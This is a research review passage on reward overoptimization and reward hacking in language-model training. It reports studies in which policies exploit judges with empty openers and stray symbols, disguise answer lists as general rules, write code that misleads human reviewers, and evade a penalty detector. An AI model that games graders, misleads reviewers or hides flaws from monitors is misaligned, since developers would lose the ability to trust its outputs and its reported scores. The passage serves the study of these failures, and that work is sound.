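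To express how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained policy's output probabilities differ from those of the starting policy. They defined d as the square root of this divergence. For best-of-n selection the divergence depends only on n: it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a d of about 2.4. Two simple curves fitted the change in true quality, R:

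- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − β d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets the early gain and β the later loss, and both are constants fitted separately for each method. On the first curve, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. On the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They warn against using d to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy to get the same improvement.

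Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. The quality of a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy as that of one with 1.2 billion, though the larger policy gained less because it started out better. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which in these experiments had the same effect on true quality as stopping the training early.

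The fall in true quality after the peak suggests that the reward model's errors were not only random noise. Under standard assumptions, random noise would make true quality rise more slowly than the score, but would not make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing kinds of answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, which the reward model scored unreliably. They also thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

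Overoptimization also occurs with *direct alignment* methods, which train a policy on preference data without building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences.

The other extension concerns how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain in true quality cannot exceed

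σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, σ the spread in quality among answers and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller of the two terms, the limit on the gain grows in proportion to d. Once the logarithm is smaller, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit, because the data contain no more information to exploit.

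Aouad and colleagues then varied M from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gain did grow roughly with the square root of log M, although log M itself fitted about as well for their smallest reward model. If the peak gain is proportional to that square root, 500 times as much data raises it by only about 40%. They selected among or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, so whether reinforcement learning follows the same law is an open question.

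### Which error the policy exploits first

These curves average over all of a reward model's errors, so they don't show which error a policy will exploit, or whether it will find one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) showed in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the first exploit can be predicted before training, at least in a small and controlled setting.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with a reference solution, and its verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker, which was never used to train the policy, provided the ground truth. The researchers studied 14 patterns that earlier work had found to fool judges. None contained any mathematics; examples include a stray symbol and an unsupported claim that the answer is correct.

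Each judge's miss rate for a pattern is how often the judge accepted that pattern when it was submitted as the answer to 471 problems. Each starting policy was also sampled 4,000 times for each set of problems to measure how often it produced the pattern unprompted. Multiplying the two rates gives the pattern's exposure, which is easiest to read as the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per training step.

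The policy wrote 256 answers per step in these experiments. A pattern that appears in 1% of answers and gets past the judge 80% of the time is rewarded 256 × 0.01 × 0.8, or about 2.0, times per step. A pattern that appears in 3% of answers and gets past the judge 20% of the time is rewarded about 1.5 times. The first pattern has the higher exposure even though the policy produces it a third as often. Total exposure across all kinds of flawed answers is the undetected flaw rate, q × m, times the number of answers per step.

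The small policy almost never produced the patterns on its own. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 instances in 174,760 answers, too few for training to reinforce. So before the reinforcement learning, they added a short round of fine-tuning on examples that included the patterns. Each pattern appeared in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these rates among the patterns from one starting policy to the next. Because the same judge scored the same patterns at different frequencies, they could separate the effect of frequency from that of the judge's weakness.

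The study included 36 main training runs of 300 steps, with seven judges. It counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test answers that followed the pattern, were wrong, and passed the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

| Main runs | Number | With exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Four core judges, hard problems | 12 | 7 |
| Four core judges, easy problems | 12 | 0 |
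| Three further judges, hard problems | 9 | 5 |
| No planted patterns, hard problems | 3 | 0 |

In all 12 runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2. Doubling the exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began, as one would expect if a pattern needs a certain number of rewards to take hold. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs.

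A judge's accuracy on the policy's normal answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. One judge had 97.9% balanced accuracy on these answers, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from had 93.3%, and the policy exploited that model in one run of three. Fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate on real attempts at a solution but much more likely to accept a few empty ones.

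### Why hard problems make a false pass valuable

Nothing took hold on easy problems, although some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4. The reason probably lies in how GRPO turns rewards into training updates. It takes the difference between each answer's reward and the average of its group, here eight answers, and divides it by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from that answer. If a share a of the eight answers passes, the advantage of each passing answer is

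√(7(1 − a) / 8a).

A passing answer's advantage is about 2.5 when it is the only one of the eight to pass, but about 0.54 when six pass. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers on the hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and almost two-thirds on the easy ones. A wrongly accepted answer therefore received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

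The difficulty of the problems can also determine whether training makes a pattern more or less common. If the judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time, training makes it more common where 20% of all answers pass, because it does better than average, but rarer where 65% pass. The second pattern in the example above, which has a 20% acceptance rate, would therefore gain nothing on the hard problems despite earning 1.5 rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar case when they repeated one run and banned its most successful pattern. They had predicted that a pattern with a 30% acceptance rate would take over, but it stayed rare because the judge was accepting 26% of all answers. A score that subtracts the average acceptance rate separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did.

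The runs with a banned pattern are also a small test of whether patching a judge's known errors helps. In two runs, the researchers banned the pattern that had originally won. Another pattern took its place, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. In two other runs, they banned the pattern that the judge accepted most often, which didn't help because the same pattern won as before.

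Exposure predicts which error a policy exploits first, but the policy can later move to one that the judge misses more reliably. In six runs a second pattern took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once one exploit fills most of a group, the average reward rises to that exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate can still become more common.

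The evidence is limited because the 12 runs with exploitation began from only three starting policies, and because the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Six further runs partly address the second limitation. In these, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that the pattern with higher exposure was lower on one of the two factors that determine exposure. They recorded their predictions before training, and the pattern with higher exposure prevailed in all six runs.

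### Exploits that nobody planted

Larger policies have found similar exploits without help. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed by accident. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and a model ten times its size judged its answers against reference solutions. During the run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When the researchers gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions, 94% of its answers were only the same short heading, the kind that normally introduces a line of reasoning. The judge marked about 90% of the policy's answers correct.

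A policy can probably find such an exploit easily. Models often begin an answer with a stock phrase, so the policy only had to stop early, and doing the same thing then earned it a reward on nearly every question.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such empty answers on a range of judges, using questions from five benchmarks. They also measured how well most of the judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

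| Judge | Empty answers accepted, on average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned and repaired | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o agreed with people almost equally well, yet Qwen accepted more than four times as many empty answers. Larger judges were not safer, and the two largest Qwen judges did worse than the mid-sized ones. The researchers suspect that a large judge tends to solve the problem itself and then compare its own solution, rather than the policy's answer, with the reference. When they left the question out of the judge's input, the share of empty answers to grade-school arithmetic problems that the 72-billion-parameter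 judge accepted fell from 88% to zero. Asking a judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the larger Qwen judge's average error rate to 51% but raised the smaller one's from 13% to 40%.

To repair a judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by another model, kept only the opening sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary judging examples. Most of the improvement over the original model came from the ordinary examples, but the fragments cut the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9% (last two rows of the table). Accuracy fell by half a point on one public test of judges and rose by about two points on a harder one.

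None of the ten test answers appeared in the repaired judge's training data, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. But the test answers still closely resemble the fragments, and the researchers do not report training a policy against the repaired judge. The experiment therefore does not show whether a policy would have found a different error, as Lyu and colleagues' policy did when they banned a pattern.

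Newer judges reject most of these answers without any repair. Lyu and colleagues audited two models released in 2026. One accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems. The other was fooled by essentially one pattern, which it accepted on 85% of problems. That one error would be enough for a policy to exploit if the policy already produced the pattern occasionally.

The exploits can also be more varied than a repeated phrase. An agent being trained for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in simulated environments, learned to put increasingly complicated code into its outputs, which led the judge to accept failures. Adding a check on output style stopped this. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B, given enough training, found patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

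### Shortcuts that look like solutions

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied an exploit that takes more skill than an empty answer in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Their checker is a fixed program, not a learned judge, so the experiment shows how a policy exploits an incomplete check rather than a model's mistakes. Each task describes a set of trains, some labelled eastbound and some westbound, and asks for a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tests only whether the proposed rule correctly labels every train in the example, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a general rule.

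To detect this shortcut, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. The renaming breaks an answer that only lists names, but not one that states a real rule. Across 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 took the shortcut 4 times, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano took it 368 times. More than 90% of the shortcuts came in the harder half of the tasks. Models that, as far as is known, had not been trained with automatically checked rewards never took it.

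Some answers hid the list in the syntax of a general rule, so they looked like real solutions at a glance. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that training may favour concealment as well as exploitation. That goes beyond their evidence, because the checker accepts an undisguised list just as readily, so it doesn't reward hiding it. A learned judge would reward disguise if it rejected obvious lists but passed disguised ones.

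Their training experiment supports the more basic claim that the checker causes the shortcut. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original check and the other by the check with renamed objects. For the first 250 steps, the copy trained on the original check scored about equally well under both, so a developer who stopped at step 200 would have seen no sign of the shortcut. After that, its score on the original check kept rising while its score on the check with renamed objects levelled off, and by the end the gap had reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. The copy trained with renamed objects developed almost no gap.

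### Whether subtle flaws follow the same rule

Most of these exploits are crude. A person would immediately notice an empty answer, for example. The one study that predicts which exploit a policy will find used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it had to plant the patterns because no exploit appeared within 300 steps without them. Subtle flaws in a program could well behave differently.

Bugs that the critic misses could be harder to learn, because each may be specific to one task. A policy rewarded for a hundred unrelated bugs may not learn a habit that carries over to the next program.

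On the other hand, a critic can reward flawed programs without anyone planting bugs. About 12% of the coding attempts that Hu and Chong collected were failures that the critic passed. At 256 attempts per step, that would be about 31 wrongly rewarded programs per step, compared with the 1.92 per step that was enough for the policy to learn a single pattern in Lyu and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough, because those 31 would be spread over many kinds of flaw.

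Under GRPO, a kind of flaw should become more common only if the critic misses it more often than it accepts the policy's other attempts at the same task. Hu and Chong's critic accepted about 68% of all attempts but only 36% of failed ones, so the typical failure would get a below-average reward and become rarer with training. Few flaws would meet the condition on tasks the policy can usually solve. On tasks where nearly every attempt fails, the average acceptance rate would drop towards 36%, and any kind of flaw that the critic misses more often than that would spread. This prediction is derived from GRPO's formula and assumes that the critic's error rates are about the same across tasks.

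The best evidence on subtler exploits comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions, using a judge that marked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. They did not plant any exploits for the policies to find. A panel of three stronger models marked the same answers. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check, and they counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

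With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The judge's score climbed throughout, while the panel's score levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter one.

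The judge gave wrong credit through ordinary marking errors. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points that were implied but never stated, or mistook a related idea for the required one. These errors are much closer to what a code critic might overlook than a stray symbol is. The mix of errors hardly changed during training, which suggests that the policy exploited the judge's existing weaknesses more often, as the exposure account would predict, and did not discover new ones.

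Part of the rise may occur because the policy learns to meet the easy criteria, which leaves the hard ones. A larger share of new credits on hard criteria would be mistaken even if the policy had learned nothing about the judge. Stroebl and colleagues saw the same effect when they let models retry programming tasks. But this effect can't explain the decline on the separate benchmark, which shows that the answers got worse.

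A better judge made a large difference. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, which agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, 15% to 28% of new credits were wrong, and the share did not grow. The policy was still improving on the medical benchmark when training ended. But Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their panel consists of language models that may share some of the judge's errors.

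Even the stronger judge could not make up for what the criteria left out. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% penalised it for errors or unwanted content. When the three panel models compared answers using the criteria, they preferred the trained medical policy to the original on 86% of questions. Without the criteria, they preferred the original on 78%, mainly because the trained policy's answers were longer, less relevant and less accurate. A code critic that looks only for certain kinds of bug has a similar gap, since it does not penalise the policy for other kinds of mistake.

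## Code trained against a critic: fewer flaws or less visible ones

The training experiments described so far used mathematics problems, logic puzzles, and medical and scientific questions. A few research groups have trained code-writing models using rewards that include a vulnerability detector's output. These models could earn more reward either by removing security flaws or by writing flaws that the detector misses.

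### A learned detector as the reward

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) used a learned detector in SecCoderX, the method they present in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. To make the detector, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 37,000 labelled examples, each with a step-by-step analysis by GPT-4.1. They then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. The detector receives the code and the type of flaw to look for, which is easier than an open-ended search.

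Across four public test sets, the detector caught 81.2% of vulnerable functions on average, and 59.4% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. The test sets appear to contain equal numbers of vulnerable and sound functions. If so, the detector wrongly flagged about 80% of the sound functions in PrimeVul, 61% in SVEN and 27% in R2Vul. The PrimeVul rate is almost as high as the rate at which it flagged vulnerable functions there. The last stage of the detector's training had used R2Vul's training data. Averaged over all four sets, and on the same assumption, the catch rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by only about 22 points, so the reward favoured secure code only slightly.

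Training also required tasks on which the policy would sometimes write a flaw. Wu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write about 24,000 realistic programming tasks in five languages. Each was likely to lead a programmer to write a particular type of flaw, though none included a request for unsafe code.

These tasks came without unit tests. To keep the policy from satisfying the detector with useless code, the researchers compared each program with the one that the model had written for the same task before training. The reward was

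r = F + V + L + V × L × (1 + S).

F is 1 for correct formatting. V is 2 if the detector passes the program and 0 if the detector flags it. L is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or longer. S measures how closely the program's structure matches the original's, from 0 to 1.

A well-formatted program of acceptable length scores 2 if the detector flags it and between 6 and 8 if the detector passes it. An empty program would also pass the detector, but its length score would reduce its total to −3. The guards therefore discourage deleting code. They don't separate a repair from a small edit that changes the verdict but leaves the flaw in place, because both preserve the program's length and structure.

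Wu and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO, sampling ten programs per task and going through the tasks five times. They kept the detector frozen, whereas some systems train the critic together with the coder.

### What other checkers found

The researchers evaluated the trained models on two benchmarks that don't use the reward model. CyberSecEval searches the source code for known insecure patterns. CWEval runs each program against security tests and functional tests. The last column of the table weights each safe program by the share of functional tests it passed.

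| Model | Safe on CyberSecEval | Safe on CWEval | Safe on CWEval, weighted by function |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 64.5% → 73.6% | 23.5% → 24.4% | 19.0% → 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 62.4% → 68.7% | 32.8% → 42.0% | 30.4% → 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.5% → 69.4% | 33.6% → 38.7% | 32.9% → 34.3% |

The CWEval gains are hard to explain as evasion alone, because CWEval's tests attack the running program. Learning only to sway the reward model would not be expected to improve results on those tests. But CWEval has only 119 tasks, so the larger Qwen model's gain amounts to six programs and CodeLlama's to one. The larger Qwen model's programs also passed fewer of CWEval's functional tests after training (56.1%, down from 60.2%).

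In an ablation, the researchers repeated the training without the detector's verdict in the reward. The larger Qwen model's safe share on CyberSecEval was then 60.0%, slightly below where it had started, so the detector accounts for the whole gain there. On CWEval, 43 of the 119 programs (36.1%) were safe without the detector's verdict, compared with 40 before training and 46 with the full reward, so including the verdict made a difference of only three safe programs.

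Removing the length score reduced safety about as much as removing the detector did. Wu and colleagues suggest that limiting length steers the policy toward local repairs. Removing the structure score raised the share of safe code by 2 points on average but lowered functionality by 5.6 points.

The larger gain on CyberSecEval is weaker evidence, because its checker looks for patterns and does not run the code. In one of the paper's examples, the model before training copied a string into a buffer it had just sized to fit, using a copying function that security guides discourage. After training, it used a length-limited function. Wu and colleagues count the first version as vulnerable because the string could grow between the measurement and the copy. Nothing in the task would make it grow, so the training replaced a risky habit but may not have removed an exploitable flaw. A pattern checker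 would score the change as a full improvement either way.

SecCoderX is still the best published sign that training against a learned detector can lower the flaw rate. Whether the remaining flaws became harder to detect is unknown, because Wu and colleagues measured the detector's miss rate on public test sets and not on the policy's own programs, before or after training. A small change could matter. On CWEval, the share of unsafe programs from the larger Qwen model fell from 66.4% to 61.3%. If the detector missed 18.8% of these flaws at first, a rise to 20.4% would be enough to leave as many undetected flaws as before. On CyberSecEval's figures, the miss rate would have to reach 23.6%. (This matters to a developer who also uses the detector to screen the finished model's code. For a developer who screens nothing, the flaw rate alone measures the harm.)

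### Rewards from program analysis

An earlier method, REAL, uses program analysis instead of a learned detector. Yao, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025). Their analyser traces whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query, without passing a safety check. Each task has unit tests, so REAL doesn't need SecCoderX's comparison of each program with an earlier one. The reward is a weighted average of the analyser's score, 1 or 0, and the share of unit tests passed, with a penalty of −1 for code that does not run.

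The reward needed both the tests and the analyser. In early experiments that rewarded only the analyser's verdict, the policy learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments. When Yao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on unit tests alone, the share of its database programs that passed the analyser fell from 88% to 6%. Training for working code can evidently make a policy's code less secure when the reward doesn't penalise insecurity.

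With the combined reward, the share of programs that both worked and passed the analyser rose from 11.0% to 61.6% on a general security benchmark, and from 58.8% to 85.9% on the database tasks. Every one of the database programs passed the analyser after training. This could happen if the policy had stopped writing flaws, or if the analyser missed every flaw that remained. The evaluation can't distinguish these cases because the same analyser provided both the reward and the grade.

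Using the same analyser for training and scoring also biases one of the paper's comparisons. Yao and colleagues trained a second set of models on security tests instead of the analyser, and those models scored lower on the analyser. This could be because the analyser provides a better training signal, or only because each set of models adapted to its own reward.

### Rewards compared on hidden tests

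Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, made the comparison that REAL's evaluation lacks. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on several security rewards and graded all of them on tests that no reward had used. The rewards included REAL's analyser, SecCodePRM (a learned model that scores the security of code) and their own system, FALCON.

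FALCON evaluates a program's behaviour rather than the appearance of its code. A language model writes scripts that run the program on hostile inputs, and the system records the result, such as a crash or an unauthorised file access. During training, the system used only fixed rules to identify violations, so no language model's judgement lowered the reward. Unit tests supplied the other half of the reward in every case.

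| Security reward | Secure and working, 3B model | Secure and working, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM (learned) | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL's analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |

Each policy's training reward rose steadily, but hidden-test results improved much less with the first two rewards than with FALCON. When the 3-billion-parameter model was trained on either of those two rewards, its hidden-test performance eventually declined while the reward kept rising. Le and colleagues ran each configuration with three random seeds, so a single unlucky run probably doesn't explain these results.

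This is the clearest case of a security reward diverging from security in code, and it follows the same pattern as the curves that Gao and colleagues found for reward models. But it doesn't show that flaws became less visible. The reward includes unit tests, and the hidden measure requires a program to be both secure and working, so a policy could also produce this result by overfitting to the training tasks. If the detector's half of the reward rose on the same programs whose flaw rate rose, the detector must have been missing more flaws or raising fewer false alarms, but Le and colleagues don't report the two halves separately.

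In their repair experiment, which involved no training, GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs for CWEval's tasks and revised them over five rounds, using feedback from one of four sources. The researchers tracked how many programs each source rated secure and how many were actually secure and working.

| Source of feedback | Change in share it considered secure | Change in share secure and working |
|---|---|---|
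| Tests written by a language model | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 points | none |
| CodeQL, a widely used code analyser | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |

A language model that read the code approved many more programs by the end of training, although no more of them were secure and working. This could mean that the coding model had learned to hide its flaws, but approval can also rise without any change in the number or visibility of flaws if the judge often objects to sound programs. In a separate test on programs with known flaws, GPT-5-mini missed 30% of flaws when it read the source code and raised false alarms in 51% of sound cases. With so many false alarms, the coding model could have gained approval by rewriting sound programs until the judge stopped objecting, which would waste effort but do no harm.

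FALCON's advantage probably depends partly on how the code is graded. CWEval's hidden tests also run the program, so they resemble FALCON's reward more than an analyser's. Le and colleagues wrote the detection rules from public definitions of each weakness and did not tune them to the benchmark, which reduces this concern. FALCON's rules missed only 2.6% of flaws in the same test, but the inputs were already known to expose them. If the attacking model never finds such an input, FALCON rewards the flawed program.

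### Programs that people approve

In 2024, Wen and colleagues measured both the correctness of a model's code and the visibility of its flaws, with people acting as the critic. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter code model on APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with about 34 unit tests each, and then trained it by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, with no learned critic involved.

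Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate human reviewers, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63). Ten students with programming experience then reviewed programs that the model had written for 250 problems before and after training. They had ten minutes per program, could run the code on their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements. Wen and colleagues used the full set of unit tests to determine which programs were correct.

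After training, the share of programs that the reviewers approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, though correctness had barely changed. Their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Among wrong programs, the share they approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues calculated this last share only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't have come from the model solving the easier problems.

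Reviewers put at least as much effort into the later programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test a reviewer wrote, whereas those from before training had typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so reviewers relied more on tests and less on reading the code. When the researchers instead trained a model on the full set of tests, its correctness improved and its wrong programs misled people far less often.

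Another group later re-ran the published code and concluded that faults in the set-up could explain much of the effect. Their main evidence concerns the paper's other task, answering questions about long stories, where people's approval of wrong answers had also risen by about 24 points. The training code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000, so in most cases the policy did not have the information needed to answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only reward an argument for sounding right. In the re-run, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

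The group then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy that could take long inputs, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. When they restored the truncation and kept the other changes, accuracy dropped substantially, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The choice of model or the added reasoning must therefore have mattered as well as the truncation. The group did not repeat the study with human reviewers.

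The re-examination is less damaging to the programming result. About 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit, so the policy sometimes received an incomplete task. The group did not retrain the programming model, and wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the result. The original team replied that truncation is common in popular training software, and that withholding the story imitated supervisors who have no time to check long documents. They maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accepted that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

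Given the dispute, the experiment still suggests that a policy learns to look right when it has little chance of being right, because it lacks the ability or the information. The corrected run suggests that this incentive weakens when the policy can succeed honestly. The experiment no longer shows that standard training usually makes a model misleading. In the programming task, the weak reward probably mattered too, since two simple tests gave the policy no reason to fix anything that they didn't check.

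### The measurement that would separate the two

Neither SecCoderX's evaluation nor FALCON's tracks how well the detector recognises the policy's own flaws as training proceeds. To measure this, developers could save the policy before training and at regular intervals, then have each version write several programs for the same unseen tasks. They would identify the flawed programs with a check that was not used in training, and run the frozen critic on every program, flawed and sound, to calculate each version's flaw rate, miss rate and false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is needed because, as the repair experiment shows, the critic can approve more programs even when the flaw rate and miss rate stay the same.

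The miss rate could rise simply because training removed the obvious flaws first. Comparing flaws of the same type, on tasks that both versions got wrong, would show whether individual flaws had become harder to see. A control run without the critic's reward, like the SecCoderX ablation, would show how much of the change came from the critic rather than from training in general.

A second critic, kept out of training, can show whether the flaws have become harder to detect in general or only for the first critic. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for a different fault, cheating on programming tests, which its prompts had explicitly permitted. After a policy was trained with a penalty from a simple text-based detector, that detector missed 339 of 344 cheating solutions, while a second detector not used in training still caught 96% of them. Several other detectors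 remained accurate when they supplied the penalty.

The hardest part is checking the code independently of the critic. Conventional code analysers are easy to run but too inaccurate to serve as ground truth. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 62% and 87% of working programs on one benchmark failed a security test, but the analysers flagged only about 5%. Elsewhere in the study, the analysers flagged most programs, secure or not, and did little better than chance.

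Security and function also have to be checked on the same program. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) gives an example of code that passes all its security tests because it does nothing useful. According to *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), CodeQL rated 98.5% of the programs from one security method as secure, but only 15.5% were both secure and working. Tests that run the code are better, but they can also miss errors. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that in 23 of 100 sampled tasks from one repair benchmark, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct one. People would therefore still need to review a sample of programs carefully, with more time than the ten minutes that Wen and colleagues allowed.

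The sample would also have to be much larger than current benchmarks provide. A test would need about 1,100 flawed programs from each version of the policy to distinguish a miss rate of 18.8% from 23.6%, the break-even point on CyberSecEval's figures (at a 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference). The larger Qwen model produced 79 unsafe programs on CWEval before training and 73 afterwards, so reaching 1,100 would take about 15 attempts at each task. Adding new tasks would give more information than adding attempts, because repeated attempts at one task often contain the same flaw.

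## Combining several critics

One critic may catch a flaw that another misses, so developers sometimes combine several critics into an ensemble and reward the policy based on their combined judgement. The benefit depends on whether the critics miss different flaws. Training against the ensemble reduces this benefit because it favours flaws that all the critics miss.

### Rules for combining critics

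Critics that return pass-or-fail verdicts can be combined by voting. Under a majority vote, a program passes if more than half of the critics pass it. A stricter rule rejects the program if any critic fails it. Suppose three critics each miss 20% of flaws and wrongly flag 10% of sound programs.

| Rule | Flaws missed, if misses are independent | Flaws missed, if misses are identical | Sound programs flagged, if false alarms are independent |
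|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Any of three objects | 0.8% | 20% | 27.1% |

If the critics' errors are independent, all three miss a flaw with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. A sound program passes all three with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the strict rule rejects 27.1% of sound programs.

These false alarms weaken the training signal. A policy's gain from fixing a flaw is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0.70 for one critic. If the critics' errors are independent, the gain rises to 0.87 under a majority vote but only to 0.72 under the strict rule. If the critics miss the same flaws but raise different false alarms, the strict rule lowers the gain to 0.53, worse than with one critic. A developer screening finished code who can tolerate discarding sound programs may still prefer the strict rule because it lets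 the fewest flaws through.

Real critics fall between independent and identical. Suppose no critic can detect 5% of flaws, and the critics' misses on the rest are independent. If each critic misses 20% of flaws overall, 5.4% of flaws get past all three, and adding more critics can't bring that below 5%. If training made half of the policy's flaws undetectable, about 50% would get past all three.

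Critics that return scores allow other rules. The ensemble can take the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

mean score − λ × variance of the scores,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. An answer with scores of 9, 2 and 1 has the same mean as one with three scores of 4. The minimum favours the second answer, 4 to 1, and so does the penalty, because the first answer's high score comes from a single critic that may be wrong. With scores of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, taking the minimum is the same as rejecting a program if any critic objects.

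### Reward-model ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested these scoring rules on the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues had measured, again using a large reward model to stand in for true quality. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial values of the output layer and the order of the examples. In some experiments, the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the data to imitate disagreement among human raters.

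In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the data contained wrong labels. Quality never fell when the ensemble used its members' minimum score or penalized disagreement among them. It still fell when the ensemble used the mean score and labels were wrong, because one member that badly overrates an answer can raise the average.

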